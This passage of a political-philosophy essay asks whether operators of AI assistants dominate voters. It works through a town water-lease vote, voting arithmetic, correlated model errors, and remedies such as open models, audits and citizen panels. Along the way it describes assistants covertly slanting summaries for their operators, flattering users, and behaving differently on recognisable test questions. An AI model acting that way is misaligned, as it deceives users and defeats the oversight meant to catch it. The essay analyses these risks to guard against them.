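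By these standards, the voter has almost no complaint. She doesn't defer to anyone, her operator is a company, and she could switch to another assistant in minutes. The company's executives may be an exception. Kolodny says that the state is ultimately just other people, and the same is true of a company. If an executive enjoyed being able to steer what voters read, he might be treating them as inferiors. But the voter has never heard of him, and it is hard to see how she could have been made an inferior without her or anyone around her noticing.

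Pettit replies that the terminology supports his reading. A *dominus* was someone who had power over others, and the slave's main complaint was surely about being at the master's mercy, with his lower rank a consequence of that. Pettit concedes that slavery and caste inspire both ideals, since so much is wrong with them that they can support more than one complaint. But he denies that inferiority better explains what is wrong with them.

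Pettit also thinks Kolodny's ideal requires too little of the law. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If inferiority were the whole problem, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well-meaning and regretting his power. Nora could also solve it by refusing to be cowed, and might even deserve some blame if she didn't. Pettit thinks neither change would be enough, because the law would still leave Nora at her husband's mercy.

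This reply is even stronger for an assistant. When an operator successfully misleads people, they don't notice, so an account that requires somebody to be aware of the relationship will miss the cases that worry people most. Kolodny's view does explain why the voter's situation arouses so little indignation, which Pettit's leaves puzzling. Nobody looks down on her, which is a reason to think her complaint is minor, but not that she has none.

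### Verdicts on four assistants

These accounts are easiest to compare on assistants that differ only in whether they slant their answers and who controls their settings. The voter's own assistant is fair, but nobody outside the company can check it. A second is just as fair, and a body answerable to the public can inspect and reverse its settings. A third slants its summaries towards the lease because its operator wants it to, and nobody can make the operator stop.

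Suppose the fourth assistant slants its summaries because the townspeople voted that every assistant must give more space to the case for public ownership of the waterworks. Everyone had an equal vote, and anyone can reopen the question. The summaries don't mention the rule, so a newcomer might think they are balanced.

For a defender of non-interference, the newcomer is equally free whoever chose the slant, since the summary misleads her as much as a company's would. Pettit would say that who chose it matters a great deal. The rule interferes with her understanding of the lease, but it doesn't dominate her if residents who opposed it can attribute their defeat to tough luck. This holds only while residents can still challenge the rule. If it also required assistants to play down the arguments for repealing it, the residents would gradually lose the control that was supposed to make it acceptable.

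| Assistant | Only prevention counts (Carter, Kramer) | Misrepresentation counts too, weighted by probability | Non-domination (Pettit) | Inferiority (Kolodny) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair and unchecked | No loss of freedom | A loss only as large as the chance of a future slant | Domination, though slight | Almost no complaint |
| Fair and checked | No loss | A smaller loss, if the check makes a slant less likely | No domination, if the check works | No complaint |
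| Slanted and unchecked | No loss, unless an answer withholds know-how | A loss that grows with the number of slanted answers | Domination and interference | Little complaint unless someone registers the inequality |
| Slanted by a rule the public chose | No loss, unless an answer withholds know-how | The same loss as from an equal slant by the operator | Interference without domination, while people can contest the rule as equals | No complaint, if everyone had equal influence |

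## What changes when a whole public relies on the same few systems

The townspeople who slanted their assistants' answers about the waterworks at least voted to do so. An operator could have its assistant hide the arguments against the operator's own power without a vote. This hardly matters if only one resident uses the assistant, but if several thousand do, the operator has some influence over the people who would have to restrain it.

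### How citizens keep power in check

Pettit doesn't think elections are enough to give people control of their government, since politicians and majorities can ignore everybody else. He thinks citizens must also watch for bad measures and be ready to organise against them, and someone has to give their objections a proper hearing. Over time, these challenges create norms about which reasons count in public argument. Politicians then drop proposals that would violate those norms, which also benefits people who never protest.

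*Digital Domination: Social Media and Contestatory Democracy* (Aytac, 2022) argues that companies such as Facebook and Twitter threaten this system. Republican theorists usually classify domination by who has the power, so domination by the state is public and domination by a husband or an employer is private. Aytac classifies it by which choices are at risk. A husband who controls his wife's work at home dominates her as a wife, but if he can also curb her political rights, he dominates her as a citizen. A company that can remove posts and suspend accounts has power over people as citizens, so he calls its power "quasi-public". He compares corporate lobbying to persuading a slave's master to mistreat the slave, and control over political speech to becoming a second master.

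Social media companies can also make some ways of arguing harder than others. Someone may want to reason patiently about euthanasia but refuse any compromise with racists, and a feed that rewards outrage makes the patient reasoning harder. Aytac would object just as much to an algorithm that made confrontation difficult, because it would also narrow people's choices. By this reasoning, an assistant that turned every angry letter to the council into a courteous one would be interfering with its users, even if the council much preferred the courteous letters.

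The argument needs changing before it applies to assistants, because an assistant isn't a forum. If the operator closes a voter's account, her neighbours can still hear her. Aytac denies that newspapers dominate their readers as citizens, since a newspaper owner may weaken readers' equal influence but doesn't control what they say. An assistant falls between a newspaper and a social network, because it tells people about problems they might complain about and helps them write the complaint.

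An assistant is also easier to leave than a social network. People stay on a social network because everyone else is there, which pushes the industry towards monopoly, whereas an assistant works equally well however many of their neighbours use it. But leaving doesn't fully protect a voter, because she will still have to live with the lease if her neighbours' assistants talk them into it. Under Aytac's distinction, the operator would be weakening her equal influence rather than dominating her as a citizen. She would still have a complaint, which switching to a rival assistant wouldn't resolve.

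### Whether the circle is vicious

To restrain an operator, people have to notice that something is wrong, describe it as a grievance, find others who share it and get someone with authority to act. They might use the operator's assistant for every step, which would give the operator influence over the check on its own power.

People can challenge an operator without going through its own assistant, so this is not a vicious circle. Users caught Grok 4 looking up Elon Musk's opinions, and the Reuters Institute's survey found that very few people get their news mainly from AI. Journalists, opposition parties, courts and rival companies can all act on a complaint, and most of them have something to gain from exposing a slant.

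Assistants will readily help write even the case against AI companies. In Persuasion's *The Humanities Are About to Be Automated*, a writer trained in political theory describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 for a publishable paper in the field. It offered five ideas, and he chose one about "epistemic domination", meaning an arbitrary capacity to shape the conditions under which a political community forms its beliefs. The draft is not an authority on the subject, since it took less than two hours and he left most of its references unchecked. Its summary for general readers named Google, Meta and OpenAI as holders of this power but left out Anthropic, which makes Claude. Nothing suggests that anyone arranged the omission, but a reader couldn't have told if someone had.

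The circle does weaken the check, especially when few people read the answers. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who read a slanted answer would notice the slant and successfully publicise it. If 50,000 people read such answers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. If 500 people in a small town read them, it is about 5%. The rate is invented, and real readers don't notice slants independently, but the contrast would hold at any low rate. A whole public is therefore far better than one user at catching a slant about a presidential election, but not much better when the subject is a small town's water lease.

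The other checks also become less independent when the people who run them use the same assistants as everyone else. A reporter who has an assistant summarise the council's papers will probably miss whatever it leaves out. Aytac gives two reasons not to rely on regulation to make up for this: laws about online speech use vague terms that companies then interpret for themselves, and legislators act more slowly than the technology changes.

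The check is most at risk when the question is about the operator itself. If the town were voting on whether to restrict AI companies, a summary slanted in their favor would help defeat restrictions that might have prevented such slanting. This would weaken the check but not eliminate it, because opponents could still print leaflets and hold meetings. Their effect would depend on how many residents still read leaflets or went to meetings.

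### Twenty followers among 101 voters

In 1946, the psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose showed in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* how a small united group can decide a vote when everybody else is divided. Suppose a town has 101 voters. Twenty do whatever one assistant suggests, and the other 81 each vote as if tossing a coin.

The assistant's side needs 51 votes. It already has 20, so it needs 31 more from the 81 voters who toss coins. On average, it will get 40.5 of their votes, with a standard deviation of √81 ÷ 2 = 4.5. It loses only if it gets 30 or fewer, which is more than two standard deviations below the average. It therefore wins about 99% of the time, although four voters in five have never consulted the assistant.

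The bloc needed for this result grows only with the square root of the number of other voters. If a million other people voted by coin toss, about 2,200 followers would be enough, or roughly 0.2% of the electorate.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the other voters decide by coin toss, which real voters don't do. If each of the other 81 has a 40% chance of supporting the assistant's side, that side wins about 66% of the time. If the chance is 30%, it wins about 7% of the time. In the electorate of a million, if the others lean 52 to 48 the other way, the bloc starts about 40,000 votes behind, and 2,200 followers are too few to change the outcome.

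Real users don't obey their assistants either. Experiments have found that conversations with AI shift people's opinions but don't determine how they vote. If the assistant raised each of its 20 users' chances of voting its way from 50% to 60%, its side would win about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if it had no influence. That is still a good deal of power, but only in a close contest. *Flood the Zone with Shit* (2025), a republican study of social media, cites a similar view of targeted advertising, that it rarely changes people's core beliefs but can affect whether they bother to vote, and that a marginal advantage may be enough when an election is close.

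When one campaign gains an advantage from a tool, its opponent can soon buy the same tool, but it can't copy an operator's control over an assistant's settings. Elections therefore correct for the operator's advantage only if a rival operator leans the other way. If another 20 voters followed a rival assistant that favoured the opposite side, the two blocs would cancel out and each side would again have an even chance. If both assistants favoured the same side, they would have 40 followers between them, and that side would win practically every time.

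### When better-informed voters make worse decisions

Unlike Penrose's arithmetic, which is about who wins, Condorcet's theorem is about whether the majority gets the right answer. It gives a reason for concern even if no operator favors any outcome. Suppose 101 independent voters, each right 60% of the time, all start to follow an assistant that is right 80% of the time. Each voter is now right more often, but the majority is right only when the assistant is, so its accuracy falls from about 98% to 80% and it makes about ten times as many mistakes.

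| How the 101 voters decide | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All judge independently, each right 60% of the time | 98% |
| 20 follow one source that is right 80% of the time, and 81 judge independently | 87% |
| All follow that source | 80% |
| Five groups of about 20 follow five independent sources, each right 80% of the time | 94% |

Mistakes tend to cancel out only when they are independent. In the second row, the 20 followers are usually right, but when their source is wrong they all vote the wrong way, and the other 81 outvote them only about a third of the time. No follower has a reason to stop, since each would be right less often without the source.

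The table overstates how accurate majorities were before AI, because it assumes voters judge independently, and they have always shared newspapers, parties and friends. The theorem also works in reverse when voters are more often wrong than right. If a misleading campaign leaves each voter right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and following the assistant would be a huge improvement. The theorem applies only to questions with a right answer, such as how long the lease runs. Whether a town should own its water may not be such a question.

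These losses can occur without anyone holding power, so they aren't domination. But an operator that can choose which mistakes its assistant makes has that power over everyone who follows the assistant.

### How similar the rival assistants are

The hopeful result in the last row of the table depends on the five sources making different mistakes. If they all made the same mistakes, the majority would be right 80% of the time, the same as a single source.

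Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got the answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make the same errors, but so did the larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A voter who checks one leading assistant against another therefore gets a less independent second opinion than she thinks.

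Different models also give similar answers when there is no correct one. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 realistic open-ended requests. When they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the responses described time as either a river or a weaver.

The models seem to differ more in their political opinions than in their metaphors or their answers to test questions. In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Llama 4 Maverick scored far below the other models, presumably because their makers trained them differently. But Republicans and Democrats in Andrew Hall's study perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. If they were right, the models differ more in how far they lean than in which direction, and their influence on the people who follow them wouldn't cancel out.

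In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He tested whether using these models narrows what people themselves express. They had people write argumentative essays alone or with one of two models. Essays written with a model tuned on human feedback were more alike than the others, while an untuned model had no such effect. The similarity came mainly from the text that the tuned model contributed, and what the writers added themselves was no less varied.

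The range of views in a town's letters page could shrink even if the range of views in the town stayed the same. This would still matter to a republican, because the council reads the letters. A resident with an unusual objection to the lease might also conclude that nobody shares it and stop looking for allies.

In *AI Epistemic Risks* (2026), a survey of the evidence by 30 researchers, Yang, Casper and colleagues say that people and AI systems learn from each other's output, in feedback loops that already make ideas more uniform and could later fragment them. They expect these loops, persuasion, and the handing over of mental work to machines to amplify each other. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), a paper from Google, which itself operates AI systems, says that models are starting to affect people's political beliefs and choice of words. There is much better evidence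 that AI makes writing more alike than that it makes a population's opinions more alike, which would take years of observation to establish.

Fragmentation would reduce uniformity, but it would weaken contestation in a different way. Aytac considers letting each social media user choose from a market of ranking algorithms, and worries that people would lose the common awareness of public affairs that they need to act together. If an assistant gives every resident a different account of the lease, they may all be dissatisfied and never discover that they share a grievance. An operator can push its users towards either extreme because it decides how much the answers vary from person to person.

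Yang and colleagues are concerned with humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well, and most of what they fear could happen with nobody in control. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists the concentration of power as a separate risk, alongside the homogenisation of beliefs and authority that nobody can audit. Republicans have good reason to keep these risks distinct, because a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, a single well-run public assistant might reduce errors, but it would put everyone's answers under one body's control.

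### Words for a grievance

Some influence acts on people before they form opinions. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) starts from the work of Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that people settle norms legitimately by giving each other reasons in a shared search for understanding. Monti argues that chatbots, which he calls "linguistic machines", can't be full participants in such a discussion because they adapt to what a person types but don't reflect on their own commitments and revise them.

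Chatbots still affect the people who can participate. A person needs words to work out what she wants, and Monti argues that chatbots gradually change which words are available to her. Suppose a resident vaguely suspects that the water company is cheating her. If her assistant always describes high bills as a problem of "affordability", she may come to want a discount. If it describes them as "profiteering", she may want the lease cancelled. Both words are fair, and neither misstates a fact about the lease.

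Monti warns of new forms of domination through "linguistic value capture", as the idea of using language models to spread particular moral vocabularies attracts political attention. A government or company that chose the vocabulary to steer people would affect how they understand their options, and under Pettit's definition it would dominate them if nobody could check its power. The definition doesn't cover a vocabulary that spread because it was common in the training text, since no one would be doing the dominating. Monti's concern is hard to test, because people who lack a word for a complaint can't report that they lack it.

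The American philosopher John Dewey offers some reassurance. He thought a public forms when people affected by a problem recognise it as shared and act on it together. They learn what they want largely by working with each other, so an assistant is only one influence among many. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes a public that formed around an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate, but patients and donors' families forced their way in. It took about ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept.

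A group like that would be hard for any assistant to mislead, since its members had conflicting interests and kept meeting. But an assistant might stop such a group from forming. A resident who would once have asked her neighbour about a strange bill, and learned that he had one too, now asks an assistant and gets a helpful answer. No one has deceived her, and she may get her money back, but she and her neighbour haven't learned that they share a problem.

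### Council chambers and kitchen tables

Philosophers disagree about where language models belong in a democracy. One position is that they should stay out of formal decisions, such as counting preferences or summarising citizens' submissions for a legislature, but may be useful in the informal public sphere, where people inform themselves and argue. On this view, citizens must be able to see that a formal procedure is fair. A council that had a model summarise 2,000 objections to the lease might reach a sensible decision, but the objectors couldn't tell whether anyone had considered what they wrote.

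Specian (2024) is more hopeful about formal settings. He proposes that democratic assemblies use language models as advisers that debate each other and offer dissenting opinions in adversarial proceedings. This should leave the human members more autonomous, because they would hear objections that a single adviser might omit. The evidence on correlated errors is a problem for this proposal, because two models with the same blind spot can debate at length without revealing it. Assigning them opposite sides would help bring out arguments that both can produce, but it would not correct their shared factual errors.

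Republicans have reason to worry about the informal public sphere. People notice abuses and organise against them there, so that is where an operator could do most to weaken the check on itself. Formal decisions leave a record that someone can appeal against, but nobody records what 5,000 residents asked their assistants at home. There is still a good republican reason to keep at least some formal bodies independent of the assistants. If citizens bring a complaint against an operator, the court or council that hears it shouldn't get its summary of the case from the same company.

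### The case that assistants widen participation

Before AI assistants, contesting a decision took time, confidence and a command of official language. People who lacked these depended on gatekeepers such as newspaper editors, party officials and lawyers, who had their own interests. Pettit worries that private media often serve sectional interests. An assistant can explain a planning notice in Bengali at any hour and then draft the objection.

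People do seem to use AI this way. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that by late 2024 AI had helped write about 18% of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The share was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees. These complaints are contestation in almost exactly Pettit's sense, because the agency can act on them.

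Complaints that take little effort to write create a problem that *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* lists among its threats as an "epistemic flood". A council that used to get 30 letters about a lease took each as a sign that somebody cared enough to spend an evening on it. If it gets 3,000 fluent letters, some from people who spent half a minute and others perhaps from nobody at all, it may stop reading them. The residents who gained a voice would then have gained less than it appears, and those who always wrote their own letters would no longer be read either.

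Aytac considers a similar defence of social media, that the platforms have given ordinary people far more opportunities to speak than they have taken away. He replies that this confuses the effect of entering a relationship with the effect of being in it. A loan gives a debtor more options, but the creditor may then dominate her by threatening to call it in. Similarly, an operator can expand what its users can do and gain uncontrolled power over them as a result.

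This is right as far as it goes, but the comparison leaves out that an assistant, unlike a loan, can help people restrain the company they depend on. It helps them complain, including about the company that runs it, and thousands of people who can read a statute and write to a regulator are a stronger check on operators than a few. For a republican, wider participation can therefore reduce the domination itself, as well as being a benefit to set against the loss of freedom. How far it does so depends on whether the assistant helps as readily with a complaint about its operator as with one about a bank, and at present the operator decides that.

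## Arrangements that would reduce the power, and what each costs

Most proposals for reducing an operator's power would make one of the first four premises false. They would make it easier for the voter to leave, stop anyone from changing the settings, or let someone other than the operator inspect or direct them. No arrangement can make premise 5 false, because it is a claim about what freedom is.

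### Switching without starting again

Someone who has used one assistant for years loses something by switching to an equally good one, because the first has learned about her circumstances. ChatGPT can already refer to all of a user's past conversations, and Gemini can draw on a user's search history. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect people to become more tied to one assistant as assistants become agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. They recommend that governments explore applying data portability rules to agents from the outset, so that people can take their data to a competitor.

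Portability would weaken the part of premise 3 that concerns dependence. But it could seem more effective than it was, since a company might hand over every old conversation but keep whatever it had inferred from them. The user also might not want a second company to hold a record of her political questions.

Easier switching achieves less if the rival assistants resemble each other. Suppose each of three assistants has a 10% chance of leaving out the strongest argument against the lease. All three will leave it out one time in a thousand if their omissions are independent, but one time in ten if their omissions always coincide. Kim and colleagues found that models often give the same wrong answers, which suggests that the real figure is well above one in a thousand.

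A voter can guard against a slant that one operator introduced on purpose by comparing its assistant's summary with one from a second company's assistant, as long as the second isn't the first company's model under another name. The comparison won't reveal a blind spot that both assistants share, but such a blind spot isn't domination if nobody chose it. The drawback is that she has to read two summaries and work out which to believe when they differ.

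### Assistants that represent the user

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar would go further and change whom the assistant works for. They distinguish a representative, who acts for one side as a lawyer does, from a go-between, who deals with both sides as a matchmaker does. Today's platforms are go-betweens that serve their own interests and largely determine what the two sides can do. A "platform agent" would put the company that runs it in that position for almost everything a user did online. An "agent advocate" would act only for its user, perhaps running on her own computer or in an encrypted private cloud.

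Kapoor and colleagues argue, partly on republican grounds, that two parties who depend on a self-interested go-between are subject to its arbitrary power, and that they would escape it if each had a representative with a duty of loyalty. Such a representative could read the council's papers for the voter, put the same question to several commercial assistants and show her where they disagreed. It could also help her contact other residents with the same complaint, which would make collective action against an operator easier.

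The paper proposes three interventions:

1. Governments should widen access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own.
2. Open standards should let agents from different makers work together safely. Credentials would identify who answers for an agent, and clearinghouses would check agents' transactions for fraud and collusion.
3. Competition regulators should stop platforms from shutting rival agents out.

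If this worked perfectly, the user would decide how her assistant behaved and premise 1 would be false. But Kapoor and colleagues assume that few people will build their own agents, so most would get one from a small company. That company could control the settings, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that it would face the same commercial temptations as a platform and might change direction later. Even if its agent were certified as loyal, the company could still change it overnight. Nobody has worked out how to make an agent reliably loyal, either.

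Kapoor and colleagues don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because each would perform only one function. A republican should be more concerned, because a clearinghouse that could refuse to deal with an agent might shut it out of much of the internet. Someone would therefore need the power to overrule the clearinghouse.

The proposal has not been tested, and according to the paper, earlier attempts to decentralise digital services have often failed. Users would probably also lose convenience, since platform companies have more data, computing power and engineers. Hundreds of millions of people already use these companies' chatbots even though alternatives exist.

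### Models that nobody else can change

A company that releases an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run a copy. If the voter runs one with automatic updates off, premise 1 no longer holds after the download. The maker can then use its power only once per release instead of every day.

This also helps with checking. Tests of a commercial assistant go out of date whenever the operator changes it, but a downloaded copy stays the same, so one person's tests remain valid for everyone who has that copy. If 60 libraries with the same copy each checked 50 randomly chosen answers and found no slant, together they would have checked the 3,000 or so answers needed to rule out a slant in one answer per 1,000. They might still miss a slant that appeared only on one topic, such as privatisation.

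The supply of open models is a weak point. Kapoor and colleagues think Meta and Google will probably use their licences to forbid agents that draw revenue away from their platforms. Chinese developers have to follow their government's rules, and although people can currently get around the resulting censorship, this may not last. Downloading a Chinese model may protect a user from its developer's later decisions, but not from censorship already built into the model.

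Running a model on her own device also gives her lower-quality help and takes more effort. Kapoor and colleagues expected that running a capable agent on a personal device would be infeasible for some time, and a smaller model that fits may misread a long contract. Its training data won't include a lease that the council drafted after training ended, so she has to supply the document herself. If she lets the model search the web instead, the search company regains some influence over what she reads.

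A library, a trade union or a residents' association could run a larger model for its members. Someone other than the user would again control the settings, but premise 4 would be false if members could read the instructions and vote out whoever wrote them. Members could lose this control without noticing, even if the constitution stayed the same, if nobody came to the annual meeting and one volunteer had the only password.

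### A public assistant

Kapoor and colleagues also want liberal democracies to build public AI that neither companies nor politicians can control. In September 2025, Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model they built with public money. This is good evidence that public institutions can produce a model, but giving the public control of an assistant is harder.

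A public assistant would give people an alternative, which weakens premise 3, and could make premise 4 false if citizens directed it on equal terms. But domination by the state (*imperium*) could then replace domination by private parties (*dominium*). For example, the council that wants to lease out the waterworks might be paying for the assistant that explains the lease.

Public broadcasters face the same problem, and some of the usual remedies would apply here too. One body could fund the public assistant for several years at a time, a second could write its instructions, and a third could hear complaints. Private assistants should remain available so that nobody has to rely on the public one. None of these bodies would be safe to trust alone, but each would have less power than a single provider.

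The arrangement can fail even if no minister ever gives an order. If the board is independent on paper but has to ask the government for its budget every year, its managers may soften an answer about government policy to protect next year's funding. Taxpayers bear the cost, and users may have to put up with a weaker model. Users' questions would also reveal their political interests to a public body, so that body would need to be unable to trace questions to individuals.

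### Audits and logs of changes

An audit leaves the operator in charge of the assistant but lets an outsider examine it. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) draw on their experience as members of the body that Meta set up to review its decisions about users' posts. They argue that overseers need to make binding decisions, control their own membership and have money that the company can't take back. The overseers should also apply standards that the company can't change for its own convenience, and publish their reasons and the company's responses. Yoshino and Lemos recommend something close to their own institution, but their conditions are stricter than a promise to hire an auditor.

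Under those conditions, an audit could make premise 4 false. An auditor that can only write reports makes it easier for others to object, but the operator still decides.

Occasional tests would miss many short-lived changes. The update behind Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 was live for 16 hours, so an auditor that checked the system at one random moment in a 30-day month would have had about a 2% chance of seeing it. The auditor therefore needs a log of every change to the instructions, filters and training. To stop the operator from rewriting the log, each entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it. Altering an old entry would then change every later code, and anyone who had kept a copy of the latest code could detect the alteration.

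The auditor also has to compare the log with answers given to ordinary accounts, because an operator could treat recognisable test questions differently. Changes to training are harder to judge than changes to instructions. OpenAI's addition of users' ratings to training in April 2025 would have looked harmless in a log, and the company didn't foresee how much flattery it would cause.

An audit can also miss problems if it tests only the model. In March 2026, OpenAI released test scenarios for comparing its models' behaviour with the Model Spec. OpenAI cautions that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which also includes features such as memory. An audit that used only those tests could pass an assistant that drew on its memory of each resident to give them a different argument for the lease.

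The voter can't check the auditor any better than she could check the operator. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that, under draft legislation from Anthropic, AI companies might pay the salaries of the evaluators who judge their models. The bill would also let the government block a model only over an imminent risk of disaster, so the government couldn't use it to block a model for slanting a ballot summary.

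Trusting an auditor can still be better than trusting the operator alone. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the operator slants its answers about the lease, and a 10% chance that the auditor would miss or hide this. If the two chances are independent, the chance of an undetected slant is 0.5%. If the auditor hides whatever its client wants hidden, the chance stays at 5% and the voter is falsely reassured. Publishing the raw material helps because journalists, rival companies and campaigners can then check the auditor for her.

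Requiring approval for every change would delay urgent repairs, so it would be better to let those go live at once and review them afterwards. Publishing an assistant's settings may also help outsiders exploit it. Koralus notes in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that agencies already sell help with appearing in ChatGPT's answers, and that centrally set criteria give them a larger target.

### Rules written by citizens

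Citizens could write an operator's rules instead of only checking them. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that participants voted on statements and added their own using Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed unsuitable statements, merged similar ones and reworded the rest as principles for training.

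The trial's organizers kept only statements that had enough support in both of the opinion groups that Polis identified. This protects minorities, but it can exclude statements that most people support. Suppose one group has 700 members and the other 300, and a statement needs a majority in each. If 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one support it, it fails despite 69% support overall. The organizers dropped statements that put the common good ahead of individual liberty, or the reverse, because the groups did not agree on them. The operator then has to decide these contested questions.

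The organisers then trained one small model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. The two sets of rules shared roughly half of their ideas, and the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. But the two models reflected similar political views, closer to liberals' survey answers than to conservatives'. The public had asked for balanced information on all sides of a question, but its rules made little difference to the political views the model reflected. One possible reason is that the organisers used the same prompts to train both models, and some of the public's principles may not have applied to those prompts. Anthropic thinks using the same prompts was probably a mistake.

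OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a trial in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, which its internal reviewers adopted, postponed or rejected. OpenAI acknowledges that it never checked the final proposals with the participants.

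Both trials were consultations. The companies chose the participants and the method, and no participant could insist on anything. The panels therefore lacked what Maas calls "participation teeth", and premise 4 remained true.

Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, published in 2024, credits the first trial with one added principle, on disability rights. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) points out that the much longer constitution of January 2026 doesn't mention the trial, and argues that publishing such a document doesn't make its writers accountable to the people it affects. Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Expert reviewers may well improve a text, but they don't give users a share in controlling it.

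Others propose bodies that the companies don't run. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a People's AI Constitution Council. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments, though it would consider how fast AI develops, not how assistants answer.

A panel with binding powers could satisfy Pettit's later standard if its members were a fair sample and other citizens could challenge its decisions. Members would have to give up weeks of their time, and the panel would be slow to react. It could also become a formality if the operator chose what it discussed, or if members prepared by asking the operator's assistant. A panel can also control a model's written rules more easily than the model's behavior. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal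 think tank, said at a Harvard event that he couldn't claim Claude always follows its constitution.

### Assistants that ask questions

Koralus and Delacroix would change how the assistant responds to the voter's request. Koralus would have it act like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has faced the main questions on a subject but doesn't try to convert her. The aim is "erotetic equilibrium", his term for a state in which a person's judgment would survive an appropriate range of further questions.

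Suppose the voter is leaning towards the lease because it would lower her taxes next year. The assistant might ask what limits the company's prices after that, who pays when a main bursts, and how the town could end the contract. If she would still vote yes after answering, her judgment is stable in Koralus's sense, and he thinks it is her own even though a machine supplied the questions. She only has to consider the questions that people who think seriously about such leases have learned to ask.

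This design targets premise 2, because an assistant that draws fewer conclusions has fewer to slant. It may also preserve people's ability to manage without help, as hints largely did for the pupils in Bastani's study.

An operator can also interfere through the questions its assistant asks. An assistant that asks about leaking pipes, repair bills and ageing pumps, but never about price rises, makes a strong case for the lease without asserting anything. In a lecture published by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Koralus recognised that a sophist can look like a philosopher, and argued that only the aim of the conversation tells them apart, not any fixed sequence of questions. If so, an auditor can't certify a conversation just by reading it, and has to look for patterns across many conversations and examine the instructions behind them.

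He also asked whether an AI would need considerable autonomy to be a genuine truth-seeker. Republicans would object to that autonomy, since a model that people can't correct is a possible master. Koralus does require users to own their systems and control the critical settings, so his proposal depends on some of the other arrangements as well as on a style of conversation.

*Designing with Uncertainty* (Delacroix, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that an assistant might express. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information, such as how much water will cost in ten years, so more data would help. Hermeneutic uncertainty, which more data wouldn't settle, arises because people can reasonably interpret the same situation differently, for example by seeing the waterworks as a business or as a common inheritance.

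Delacroix proposes making the second kind visible through "ensemble interfaces", which show answers from several differently trained models side by side instead of blending them. Communities could also experiment with the system and decide together how it expresses doubt. This would help the voter see that a summary is one interpretation among several. But whoever picks the models decides which interpretations she sees, and she could mistake several versions of the same view for a debate.

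Willis (2026), in *Bridging the Divide*, makes a related case for using language models to rehearse arguments without the social risk of trying them on other people. None of these proposals comes with results from a trial on voters. They also take more of the user's time, so people with only an evening to spare may prefer an assistant that just gives them the answer, which would leave those with the least time the least protected.

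### The water measure with three assistants

Suppose the voter prepares for the same vote with one of three assistants. The first is the closed commercial assistant she already uses. The second is an open model she downloaded in the spring and runs on her own computer. She has turned updates off and pasted in the lease. The third is a public assistant with a complete public log of its instructions and an independent auditor. A citizens' panel can remove any instruction, and residents can appeal to a court.

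| Premise | Closed commercial assistant | Open model run locally | Audited public assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone else decides what it says | True of its settings | False since the download, though its maker shaped it earlier | True |
| 2. They can use this to interfere | True | Only through a slant built in before release | True, but harder to hide |
| 3. She depends on it and can't check it | She can't check it, but could leave | She can't spot every omission, but others' tests apply to her copy | She can't check it herself, but others can, and she could leave |
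| 4. Those subject to the power don't control it | True | True of the maker's earlier choices, but nobody has power over her copy now | False while the panel and the court work |
| 5. Such power is domination even if nobody misuses it | True on the republican account | True, but little such power remains | True, but this power is controlled |

The commercial assistant probably gives her the best summary for the least effort, but its operator dominates her slightly, for the same reasons as at the start.

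The local model almost removes the domination. Its maker couldn't have known about her town's lease, so any slant it built in could only concern privatisation in general. But she may end up worse informed, because a weaker model could overlook the clause on price rises and no one would correct it. If she mainly wants to understand the contract, she could reasonably choose the commercial assistant, or ask the local model what the commercial summary left out.

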